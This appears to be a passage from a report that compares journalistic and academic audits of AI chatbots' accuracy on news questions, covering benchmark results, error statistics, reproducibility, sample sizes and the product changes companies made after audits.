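The closest academic counterpart to the broadcasters' audits is a study by Suzgun and colleagues, who tested chatbots on the day's news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles daily from six regional BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day they asked six models 25 questions from each service, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

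Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, wrote the questions from the articles. Each question asked for a single detail, such as a figure, date or place, and offered five options. The wrong options imitated typical mistakes, such as a number close to the right one. One Turkish question asked when Keçiören, a district of Ankara, separated from Altındağ. The models answered with web search switched on, and a program scored their answers.

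The table shows the percentage of ordinary questions each model answered correctly. The last two columns cover a separate set of 100 questions with false premises, which the researchers put to four of the models.

| Model | Ordinary questions: correct | False premise: correct | False premise: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 55 | 80 |
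| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | – | – |

The scores on ordinary questions are clearly higher than those on RealTimeQA, an earlier benchmark that uses weekly news quizzes. The best systems with search scored about 60% on that benchmark in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The order of the top two models in the table means little, because the margin of error is about one percentage point and Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

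Multiple choice makes the task easier, since a model can rule out options and see what kind of detail is needed. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. If the February scores had fallen by the same amounts, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro would have answered 82–83% of questions correctly.

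### The gap in Hindi

The six models averaged 79.3% accuracy in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of accuracy in English, so the models did not have a general problem with languages other than English.

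Suzgun and colleagues think the models understood Hindi but failed to find the right Hindi pages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including every Hindi-language news outlet. The mix of subjects explains part of the gap, because BBC Hindi publishes more stories on local affairs, transport and education, on which the models did worse in every language. But the models also did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared questions on the same subject.

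Some of these errors are disagreements between sources. In the question about merchant mariners, the models' figure matched English-language sources, but the program marked it wrong because BBC Hindi had reported a lower one. A journalist would have had to find out which figure was right. The Hindi gap therefore partly measures how far the answers departed from local reporting, which matters to Hindi readers but isn't the same as the share of false answers.

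### Questions with a false premise

The researchers created the false-premise questions by changing one fact in questions about US and Canadian news and adding a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. One wrong option repeated, word for word, the BBC article's description of the nine people who died. A model that only matched the wording would choose that option, even though it listed nine people rather than six.

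GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude noticed about four in five of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway. Their scores may therefore understate how useful they are in ordinary use, where a warning that the question is mistaken could be all the user needs. However, the researchers looked for such warnings in the models' reasoning, which a user might not read. Grok, by contrast, often found the right answer without pointing out the mistake.

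### How 90% correct and 45% flawed can both be true

The best models were right more than 90% of the time in this test, yet journalists in the EBU and BBC study found a significant issue in 45% of answers. The table lists the main failure rates from both.

| Measure | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| EBU and BBC: any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU and BBC: significant issue with general accuracy | 17% |
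| EBU and BBC: significant or minor issue with general accuracy | 48% |
| Suzgun and colleagues: multiple choice, four best models | 4–10% |
| Suzgun and colleagues: multiple choice, all six models | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues: written answers on one day, all six models | 29–30% |

The broadcasters' 45% combines several kinds of failure, and the comparable figure is the 17% of answers that failed on accuracy. Most of the other failures concerned sourcing, and Suzgun and colleagues did not mark answers down for that. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% in their test even though about 15% of its answers gave no source. The EBU and BBC would have recorded a significant issue for each of those answers.

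Among written answers, the academic test had a higher failure rate (29–30%) than the broadcasters' audit (17%). Each academic question required a detail that might appear in only a few articles, and an answer that missed it failed. The broadcasters asked broader questions about widely covered stories, and their 17% excludes minor errors.

Language probably explains little of the difference between the headline figures. Hindi lowered the academic average, but the EBU and BBC did not test it. The broadcasters tested smaller languages such as Georgian, for which assistants may find few web pages, while Suzgun and colleagues did not test any comparable language.

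Most of the models in the academic test were also newer than GPT-4o, which ChatGPT ran on when the broadcasters tested it in spring 2025. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives an idea of how much this could matter. By the company's own count, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for the main version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering.

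OpenAI's figure of 20.6% for GPT-4o is almost the same as the 20% of ChatGPT's answers in which journalists found a significant problem with general accuracy. The match is partly luck, because the questions and graders were different, but it is evidence that the journalists were not unusually harsh about accuracy.

A made-up example shows how the results can be consistent. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers, and 92 contain the fact that the user asked for. Nine of those 92 contain another error that could mislead the reader, so with the eight that lack the fact, 17 answers fail on accuracy. Of the remaining 83, 28 have a bad link or leave out important context. The chatbot would score 92% on a multiple-choice test of the main fact, but 45% of its answers would have significant issues under a composite test.

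### Errors in long answers

Length also matters, because a multiple-choice question tests one claim, whereas a journalist checks every claim in an answer. The NewsBench examples of short and long answers followed a general formula for the chance of at least one error among k claims, each with a probability p of being wrong:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a chatbot gets 2% of claims wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, about 33% of its answers will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The same chatbot would score 98% on a test that checked one claim per answer.

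The formula assumes that errors are independent. Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis collected data that can test this assumption. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 each, and compared the claims with the pages each overview cited.

About 11% of claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7% of claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

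With p = 11% and k = 13, the formula predicts that 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual figure was 58%, because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same overviews. The formula therefore helps explain why long answers fail more often, but it will usually overestimate how often they do.

The 11% may also be too high. The researchers could not collect pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which some of the overviews cited. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts were also a problem because they had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The AI judge seems reliable, as human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts.

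Oumi's test for The New York Times found a similar share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim, although the proportion of individual claims that were unsupported was three times as high. The overviews it tested contained far fewer claims, so each had fewer chances to include an unsupported one.

### Expert scores in 15 countries

Some academic tests use expert judges instead of automated grading. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight free chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, such as the caste system in India and political corruption in Spain. An expert on each topic wrote or checked a short reference text. Other experts used these texts as background while they scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality,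 balance and tone. The tests took place in 2025, in English and local languages.

Average factuality scores ranged from about 3.8 in the lowest-scoring countries, including Mexico and Romania, to 4.4 in Brazil and Egypt. Balance scores were generally lower, at 3.4 in Peru and 3.5 in France and India. The chatbots usually described institutions correctly but left out the events that had made them controversial. On Romanian healthcare, they mentioned low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of hospital fires and the fact that patients had to buy their own supplies. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study also complained about missing context.

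An average score can't be converted into a failure rate. One chatbot could average 4 by scoring 4 on every answer, and another by scoring 5 on three-quarters of its answers and 1 on the rest. Users would be much worse off with the second chatbot if they couldn't tell which answers were bad.

Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots do better on countries with extensive coverage in English. The high scores for the United Kingdom and Canada and the lower scores for Indonesia and Argentina fit this pattern. But Egypt and Brazil also scored well, and experts in different countries may have applied different standards, so the scores are weak evidence about language or region.

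### Questions about British government services

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested AI models on a subject with one authoritative source. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and used an AI model to write 22,066 questions with reference answers about benefits, tax, immigration and similar matters. Most of the 11 models they tested were given 7,355 questions, while the four OpenAI models they accessed as ChatGPT were given 500.

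A second AI model split each answer into claims and checked them against the reference. The score combines precision (P), the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, with recall (R), the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but scores for individual answers varied widely. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because most of its answers matched the reference closely while a minority were very poor. Models declined to answer at most 1.4% of questions. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, argued that giving no advice on such questions is better than giving bad advice.

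The scores may be too high. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the reference on average. Suppose a reference has ten facts and Claude's answer makes 27 claims. For that answer to score 0.87, the judge would have to find at least 21 of the claims supported by the ten facts. That is possible if many claims repeat or subdivide the same fact, but it could also mean that the judge, a small Llama model, accepted unsupported claims. The researchers reported that human checks of 100 sampled outputs agreed well with the automated grades.

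The scores can be too low as well, because a true statement lowers precision if it isn't in the reference. Like the 1–5 scores in the 15-country study, they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many answers are wrong.

### Results that AI companies report

Google DeepMind (2025) published results in December on FACTS, its own benchmark for factual accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, at 68.8%. The score averages four parts, which test whether a model can answer from a supplied document, from an image, from memory and by searching the web. Models generally did worst on images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the search part, which is closest to a question about the news. It scored 93.7% on the BBC questions, so readers can learn little about accuracy from a single percentage unless they know how hard the questions were.

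For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI tested new models on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The largest GPT-5.6 model made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI points out that these conversations are especially prone to errors. The results show whether a new model fixes known failures, but not how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

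Benchmarks also differ in how they treat a model that doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, an independent benchmark, but only 15th on how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting that they don't know.

Those results are compatible. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. Another gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. The first gets more right, but it gives a wrong answer to 20 of the 30 questions it doesn't answer correctly (67%), compared with 20 of 50 (40%) for the second. The Tow Center found a similar trade-off between free and paid chatbots.

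### Where journalists and academics agree

Both groups found that linked sources do not always support the claims they are cited for. Xu and colleagues add that citing more credible sites may not solve the problem, because a site's credibility had little relation to how well it supported the claims. The sites that overviews cited were more credible on average than the whole first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the first three results.

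NewsGuard's leading prompts and the altered BBC questions used by Suzgun and colleagues also both showed that chatbots often accept a user's false premises. NewsGuard used false stories that people had deliberately spread, while Suzgun and colleagues made small changes that resemble a slip of memory. Because the weakness appeared in both tests, it is less likely to result from the way either set of questions was written.

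Outdated facts were prominent in the broadcasters' examples, such as Copilot naming Francis as the current Pope. In the academic test, only 1.8% of errors were classed as confused or outdated times, although the researchers believe some of the other categories also include such errors. Their questions began with the day's date, which may have helped the models avoid old pages. People rarely include the date, so the broadcasters' questions were closer to normal use in this respect.

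The evidence on languages is less consistent. Models answered the BBC's Russian questions almost as well as its English ones, but in NewsGuard's test chatbots did badly in Russian. Chatbots may handle ordinary Russian-language news well but struggle with propaganda, because searches in Russian return more of it.

### Where they differ

The results differ most on which products are best. Gemini had by far the highest failure rate in the EBU and BBC study but came second of eight chatbots in the 15-country study, which also tested free versions in 2025. This is probably mainly because the experts in the 15-country study did not score sourcing, which accounted for most of Gemini's failures in the broadcasters' study. Grok came first in the 15-country study and second on the BBC questions but had the highest rate of factual errors in NewsBench.

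Answer length may explain some of Claude's contrasting results. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score on the government questions, but its answers also contained the most claims, which would count against it in NewsBench. The two tests probably used different Claude models, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Human graders can detect faults that a fixed answer key would miss. On a multiple-choice question about how many extreme weather events climate change had intensified, ChatGPT's figure of 25 would have been correct, and the answer key would not have caught the misleading total that VRT's journalists noticed. It would also have missed the satirical material that Gemini presented to Radio France as news, unless the test had included a question about it.

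Academic tests are better at finding causes, because researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. Suzgun and colleagues could measure the effect of switching off web search or altering one fact in a question. The broadcasters asked chatbots to use particular sources but had no comparison without that request. Automated scoring also applied the same rule to every language, avoiding the differences in strictness that may have affected the broadcasters' results.

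## How reproducible and representative the audits are

The main audits differ in how much of their work outsiders can check and how closely they resemble ordinary use. The table compares them with the academic test by Suzgun and colleagues.

| Audit | Questions | Answers graded | Product and access route | Graders | Published materials | Baseline | Testing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
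| BBC, first study | 100 | 362 | Four chatbots, three in paid versions | 45 BBC journalists | Results, examples | None | 2 months |
| EBU and BBC | 30 | 2,709 | Free versions of four chatbots | 271 journalists | Rubric, rating counts, example questions | None | 4½ months |
| Tow Center, 2025 | 200 | 1,600 | Eight search tools, free and paid | Researchers | Data | Google search, by selection | 1 month |
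| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 30 on 10 claims | 300 | Ten chatbots | NewsGuard analysts | Rates; some prompts on request | None | 1 month |
| NPR | 30 on 15 narratives | 180 from chatbots | Six chatbots, prompts entered by hand | NPR | Grading rules | Four search engines | Tested July 2026 |
| New York Times | 4,326 | 1,609 | Google's public search page | AI models | Questions (a public benchmark) | None | 2 months |
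| Gardner (midterms) | Autocomplete questions on 63 races | October sample | Seven products, partly through the API | Not named in the announcement | Interim reports | None | Under 1 month |
| NewsBench | 3,136 | 12,542 | Four chatbots | AI judges | Method papers | None | Published May 2026 |
| Full Fact | 22 | Repeated answers over ten weeks | Five models | Full Fact staff | Questions, reference answers, analysis | None | Tested 2026 |
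| Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 | 12,600 | Six models, through the API | A program | Questions, answers, code | None | 3 months |

On 16 October 2025, six days before the EBU and BBC published their results, free users of Gemini still got the model that had been tested, 2.5 Flash. ChatGPT's default model had changed, so its results were more out of date than Gemini's.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

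An auditor who has the exact wording and settings can put the same questions to the same products again to test whether the answers are stable. Someone else who has the full original answers can grade them again to test the graders. Another team can write new questions on the same subject to test whether the conclusion depends on the particular questions, but it needs a clear definition of failure.

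An audit can be reproducible without being representative. Oumi could put the SimpleQA questions to Google every week and get a score of 91% each time without learning how AI Overviews handle current news. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers re-examined their own ranking of eight model variants, also distinguishes a stable result from a correct one. Four of the researchers' other results depended on analysis choices they had not documented, such as how long to wait before treating a slow model as unavailable. Chatbot audits involve similar choices, such as whether to count refusals.

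### Running the same test again

Companies can change a product during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google AI stopped giving written summaries around 2 February 2026, partway through the study, and returned lists of links instead. The change was uneven and seemed greater for election questions. A rerun after that date would have tested a different kind of answer under the same product name. When the researchers asked Google AI about the change, its reply mentioned accuracy and making money from search, but a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions is weak evidence.

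Audits can also prompt changes to the products they test. Google told NPR that some of the responses in NPR's test had already been updated. Rerunning the same questions would therefore overstate how well the product handles other false claims.

Even an unchanged product can give different answers to the same question. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation in October 2023 with 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. Four people on the University of Bern's network each put the questions to Perplexity, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat (now Copilot), starting a new chat every time. The researchers graded each of the 336 answers as matching an expert reference answer fully, partly or not at all.

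Two runs of the same chatbot received different grades on anywhere from 3% of the questions (a pair of Perplexity runs) to 53% (a pair of Bing Chat runs). These figures include changes from a full to a partial match, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the answers changed from right to wrong. One run of Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, while another called it a realistic possibility. Answers on some subjects didn't vary in this way; for example, all three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Nazis rule Ukraine.

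*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) more recently found less variation, though on different subjects. It put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant three times each, through both ChatGPT's website and the API, with and without web search. Between two runs under the same conditions, the model's answers differed on 4–14% of questions. The highest figure came from the website with search switched on, the setup many people would use to ask about the news. The questions tested social bias and safety, so the figures may not apply to news, where search results can change between runs.

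This kind of variation affects small tests most. If a chatbot has a probability p of failing a question, two runs will disagree on whether it fails with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. If two runs disagree on a share d of n questions, the margin of error from random variation between runs is therefore about:

1.96 × √(d / 2n)

With d at 14%, the margin is about 9.5 percentage points for 30 questions, 3.7 points for 200 and one point for 2,709. So a chatbot's score in one NewsGuard round could change noticeably if analysts asked the same 30 questions again an hour later, while the EBU and BBC's overall 45% would barely move. The ordinary margin of error already includes this variation, as well as variation from the choice of questions, so adding these margins to it would count the same variation twice.

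*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran a full set of questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, five times for each model and type of prompt. Overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Individual answers can change much more than overall accuracy does, because new errors and new correct answers partly cancel out in the total.

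When a query is repeated, a chatbot's sources may vary more than the text of its answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers based on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers used similar language. Results from smaller communities were less reproducible than those from larger ones. If news searches behave the same way, a rerun could produce a similar accuracy rate but different sourcing problems, and answers about local stories would vary more than answers about widely covered ones such as Donald Trump's tariffs. The Tow Center researchers tested sourcing but ran each query only once, and they warned that the same prompts would probably produce different outputs another time.

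### Personalisation

A chatbot may also tailor its answers to a user's location, account or earlier conversations. Auditors usually try to prevent this. IPPR switched off all personalisation features for its test of news sources, and Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in. These precautions make a test easier to repeat but less representative of what long-term account holders see.

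There is little evidence on how much personalisation affects the news chatbots provide. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT personas with different political leanings and asked it for three news articles from March 2025. The study found no relationship between the personas and the topics ChatGPT chose, but with only 30 articles in the first batch, it could have missed a modest political effect. When the request was repeated on another day, the same persona mostly received different news. An auditor comparing two users' answers would therefore need to repeat each request several times to distinguish personalisation from ordinary variation.

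### Grading the same answers again

The EBU and BBC project saved the text and links of every answer, so other journalists could grade them again. The four broadcasters that asked their questions in English could grade a sample of each other's answers without translation, which would show whether stricter grading explains part of the gap between Deutsche Welle's results and the BBC's.

Few audits report how well their graders agreed. The BBC reported this for its first study, and Forum AI and Suzgun et al. reported it for their AI graders. The EBU and BBC, the Tow Center and NPR published no figure.

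Makhortykh and colleagues show that human graders can report how well they agree without much extra work. Two people graded a sample of the same answers. Their kappa was 0.78 on accuracy, 1 on whether the answer mentioned the Russian view, and 0.96 on whether it rebutted that view. They then discussed and resolved their disagreements. The lower figure for accuracy makes sense because graders had to decide between full and partial matches, while the other two questions needed only a yes or no.

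AI judges can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial AI services by sending each the same 70 assessment requests five times on each of two days. Where possible, it used settings that should remove most randomness. Twelve of the services changed at least one assessment, and the least stable one gave differing labels for 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. Assessing medical documents is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, so AI judges may be more consistent when checking simple facts. An auditor can easily test this by running the judge twice on the same answers before publishing.

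### Reaching the same conclusion with new questions

Audits that use new questions often confirm that a problem exists but find a different rate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In Gardner's October sample, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. The two results may not conflict, because incomplete answers count towards the first figure but not necessarily the second.

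Results agree more closely when auditors use similar questions and standards. According to NPR, NewsGuard and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, had tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. This suggests that NPR's results did not depend on the 15 narratives it used. The agreement is weaker evidence of how chatbots would handle other kinds of news, since all three tests concerned false claims.

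Minor changes in wording may matter less than a change of subject. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the chatbots' answers to repeated and reworded versions of 15 questions about bird flu. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.93 when researchers repeated a question exactly and 0.96 when they reworded it. For Gemini, the two scores did not differ significantly. But these scores measure similarity of meaning, and two long answers can score highly even if one gives the wrong death toll. The rewording also kept the meaning of each question, unlike NewsGuard's leading prompts, which add a false assumption.

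### Why 2,709 answers count as about 500

Because the EBU and BBC's 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, they carry less information than 2,709 independent answers would. Statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With about 90 answers per question and an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the denominator is about 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 500. The margin of error on the 45% therefore more than doubles.

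The published results suggest that a correlation of 0.05 is realistic. The EBU and BBC reported failure rates, excluding sourcing, for the six worst questions (38–48%) and the six best (9–18%). The rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%. After allowing for chance, these limits imply a correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.07. The correlation could be different for the 45% failure rate, which includes sourcing.

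The next table shows how the same correlation would affect other designs.

| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | Effective sample size | Margin on 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 2,709 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 30 | 181 | 5,418 | 540 | ±4.2 points |
| 60 | 45 | 2,709 | 840 | ±3.4 points |
| 300 | 9 | 2,709 | 1,930 | ±2.2 points |

Doubling the number of answers to the same 30 questions would have doubled the journalists' work but barely increased the effective sample size, which could not have exceeded 600 (30 / 0.05) however many answers they graded. Spreading the same number of answers over 60 questions would have helped much more, though the broadcasters would have had to translate and research twice as many questions. The large number of answers still allowed comparisons between assistants and between broadcasters on identical questions.

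Before collecting any answers, Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 197 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, equivalent to about ten percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The NewsGuard and NPR tests asked each chatbot thirty questions, which is enough to reliably detect only much larger differences. Encarnación and colleagues also used a statistical model that treats repeated answers to the same question as related.

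The EBU and BBC chose their questions partly because many broadcasters had published material on them. A 4.4-point margin of error describes how much the result might vary with other questions of that kind, but it doesn't cover how much the result might differ for the questions people normally ask.

### What people ask chatbots about the news

Most news audits use questions that journalists wrote or that people typed into search engines, and these may differ from what people ask chatbots. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, a background paper for researchers, argues that automated monitoring is meaningful only if it mirrors real interactions, and calls for large studies of how people use chatbots.

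Surveys give some indication of how people use chatbots. In NPR's November 2026 article on the midterm test, McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. In a 2026 poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, only 9% of US voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. Among those who had used it for political information or might do so, the most common purposes were summarising news or political topics (44%) and checking facts (43%). The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts and helped run the poll.

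People's interest in fact-checking weakens Google's objection that NPR's questions were unusual. Few people ask about a particular Russian fabrication, but asking whether something really happened appears to be common. Requests for summaries are harder to test because many different answers can be right. When a user asks for three important stories, a grader therefore has to judge what the chatbot left out as well as whether its statements are true.

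Records of real conversations show what people type into chatbots, which surveys can't. *WildSEEK* (2026) used AI models to classify more than 1.8 million prompts from public collections of chats. People asked for a specific, checkable fact more often in questions about politics, health and law than in questions about morality and religion. This supports using factual questions in audits, though not necessarily questions about details as obscure as the date a district of Ankara was created. People whose chats end up in public collections may also differ from typical users.

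The audits emphasise elections, but people's interest in politics may be broader. The analytics company Evertune estimated from its panel of conversations that people sent about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August 2026, compared with 40,000 about the midterms. If companies published aggregated data on chatbot use, auditors could choose questions in proportion to what people ask.

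### Which products and conversations to test

Most audits give every product equal weight, even though some are used much more than others. In Evertune's data, 70–85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Gemini came second, and Copilot and Perplexity together accounted for a tiny fraction.

Weighting chatbots by how much they are used would change some audits' results much more than others. If 80% of the questions went to ChatGPT, 15% to Gemini and 5% to the other two, the EBU and BBC's overall failure rate would be about 42% instead of 45%. The fall is small because Gemini, the worst performer, is also popular. In the midterm test, however, Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, about 13% of the answers from those two contained clear errors, compared with about 2% from the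 other five. A voter who used ChatGPT or Gemini was therefore probably less likely to see a clear error than the overall rate of 5.1% suggests.

The EBU and BBC chose to test free versions, which seems right for measuring what most people see. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users, according to OpenAI figures cited by Encarnación and colleagues. Subscribers probably ask more questions each, so their share of answers would be larger than their share of users. An audit of paid versions could still show whether subscribers get better answers.

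The EBU and BBC left out Google's AI Overviews, a choice that has become harder to justify. In IPPR's test, published in January 2026, Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of 100 news queries. Many people see these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot.

Nearly all the audits also stop after one answer. The EBU and BBC argued that their questions broadly matched three of the five most common uses of AI for news in a 2025 Reuters Institute report, including asking follow-up questions. But the test used a new chat for each question, so even questions that resembled follow-ups in subject had no earlier conversation behind them. In a real conversation, the user might challenge an error and get a correction, or build on the error and get several more answers based on it.

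Auditors could test this by adding a fixed second message, such as a request to check the evidence, and grading both answers. They would need to send it after correct answers too, because a chatbot might abandon a correct answer under pressure. The exchange would still be simpler than a real conversation, but it would show how often a cautious user could get a better answer after a bad first one.

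### The missing human baseline

None of the audits in the table asked people to answer the same questions under the same conditions. NPR's comparison with search engines shows what information people could find, but not what they would conclude from it. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, was giving his expectation as an experienced teacher, not a measurement, when he told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine.

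Research on newspaper errors shows why a baseline matters. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people named as sources in 14 American newspapers to check the stories. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists found a significant or minor accuracy problem in 48% of answers. These figures are not evidence that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers, because sources know details that an outside grader would miss and may object to an accurate account that they dislike. A local story also requires original reporting, while a chatbot mostly restates what others have published.

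The comparison does show that a high error rate is not unique to chatbots when errors of every kind are counted. It would be more useful to know how often journalists make errors that would mislead a reader, by the standard the EBU and BBC applied to chatbots. Newspapers' published corrections can't be used to measure this, because they include only the mistakes that someone noticed and an editor agreed to correct.

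Current articles may not be a purely human baseline either. Russell and colleagues (2025), cited by Suzgun and colleagues, audited 1,500 American newspapers and estimated that about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated, usually without disclosure.

A small test comparing journalists with chatbots would be practical. Broadcasters could give 20 journalists the same 30 questions, allow ten minutes for each, or five hours per journalist, and mix the 600 answers with the chatbots' before grading. Graders might recognise a chatbot's style, so an editor would have to put all the answers into a common format without changing their content. The organisers could also recruit ordinary readers, whose results would be more relevant to people deciding whether to use a chatbot or search the web themselves.

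### What an audit should publish

In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations. Audits of news answers need some extra details, because both the products and the facts change. An audit should publish:

- Every question exactly as the tester entered it, in each language, with an explanation of how the auditor chose it. Questions for reuse can stay secret until the last round that includes them.
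- The product, model version, subscription, access route, search setting, location, and date of each answer.
- The full answers and links, with saved copies of the cited pages where copyright allows.
- The rubric, the individual grades and a measure of grader agreement. For an AI judge, this should include how often it wrongly fails good answers and passes bad ones.
- Separate rates for each criterion and for refusals, with margins of error that allow for several answers to the same question.
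- Results from repeating at least some questions, including how often the sources changed.
- The result of an alternative, such as a search engine or a person, on the same questions.

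## What the audits have changed at companies and regulators

The best-known change to an AI news product, Apple's suspension of its AI news summaries, followed BBC complaints about errors in a product already in use, not an audit. An optional feature on Apple's newest iPhones used AI to summarise app notifications. In December 2024, some users received a summary with the BBC's logo that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Other false summaries with the logo said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

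The BBC complained about Apple's AI-generated news alerts in December 2024, and in January Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the promise drew further criticism. Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025 after another error, this time in a summary of Washington Post content.

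The timing is strong evidence that outside pressure caused the suspension, but it is unclear how much the BBC contributed, because the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders and others had also pushed Apple to act. The BBC published its first audit in February, after the suspension, and it didn't cover Apple's feature.

Apple stopped the errors by removing the summaries. According to Silicon Republic, it planned to bring them back in italics, with a warning that the feature was still in testing and a way to turn summaries off for individual apps from the lock screen. These changes would help people recognise or avoid AI summaries, but wouldn't make the summaries more accurate.

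### Repairs to reported questions

Microsoft made the clearest change in response to an audit. After NPR tested Bing's AI summaries in July 2026 and shared the queries on which they had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries, which is good evidence that the test prompted the change.

Removing failed AI summaries can raise Bing's success rate without improving the summaries themselves. If Bing had shown 14 summaries and eight had failed, removing those eight would raise the rate from 43% to 100% without producing any new correct answers. Users may still benefit, since AI summaries failed more often than ordinary search results in NPR's comparison.

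Other companies described their changes less precisely. Google told NPR that it had updated some of the responses. DuckDuckGo said it "continuously" fixes answers that users flag, which describes a routine rather than a response to NPR. After the midterm election test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. That claim is broader than saying it had fixed a list of queries, but harder to check.

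| Change | Evidence that outside scrutiny caused it | Evidence of better answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apple suspended news summaries | Strong, but from complaints rather than an audit | None, because Apple removed the feature |
| Bing stopped showing summaries for reported queries | Strong | None |
| Google updated some responses in NPR's test | Moderate, from the company's statement | None |
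| Microsoft improved Copilot's election answers | Moderate, from the company's statement | Only the company's statement |

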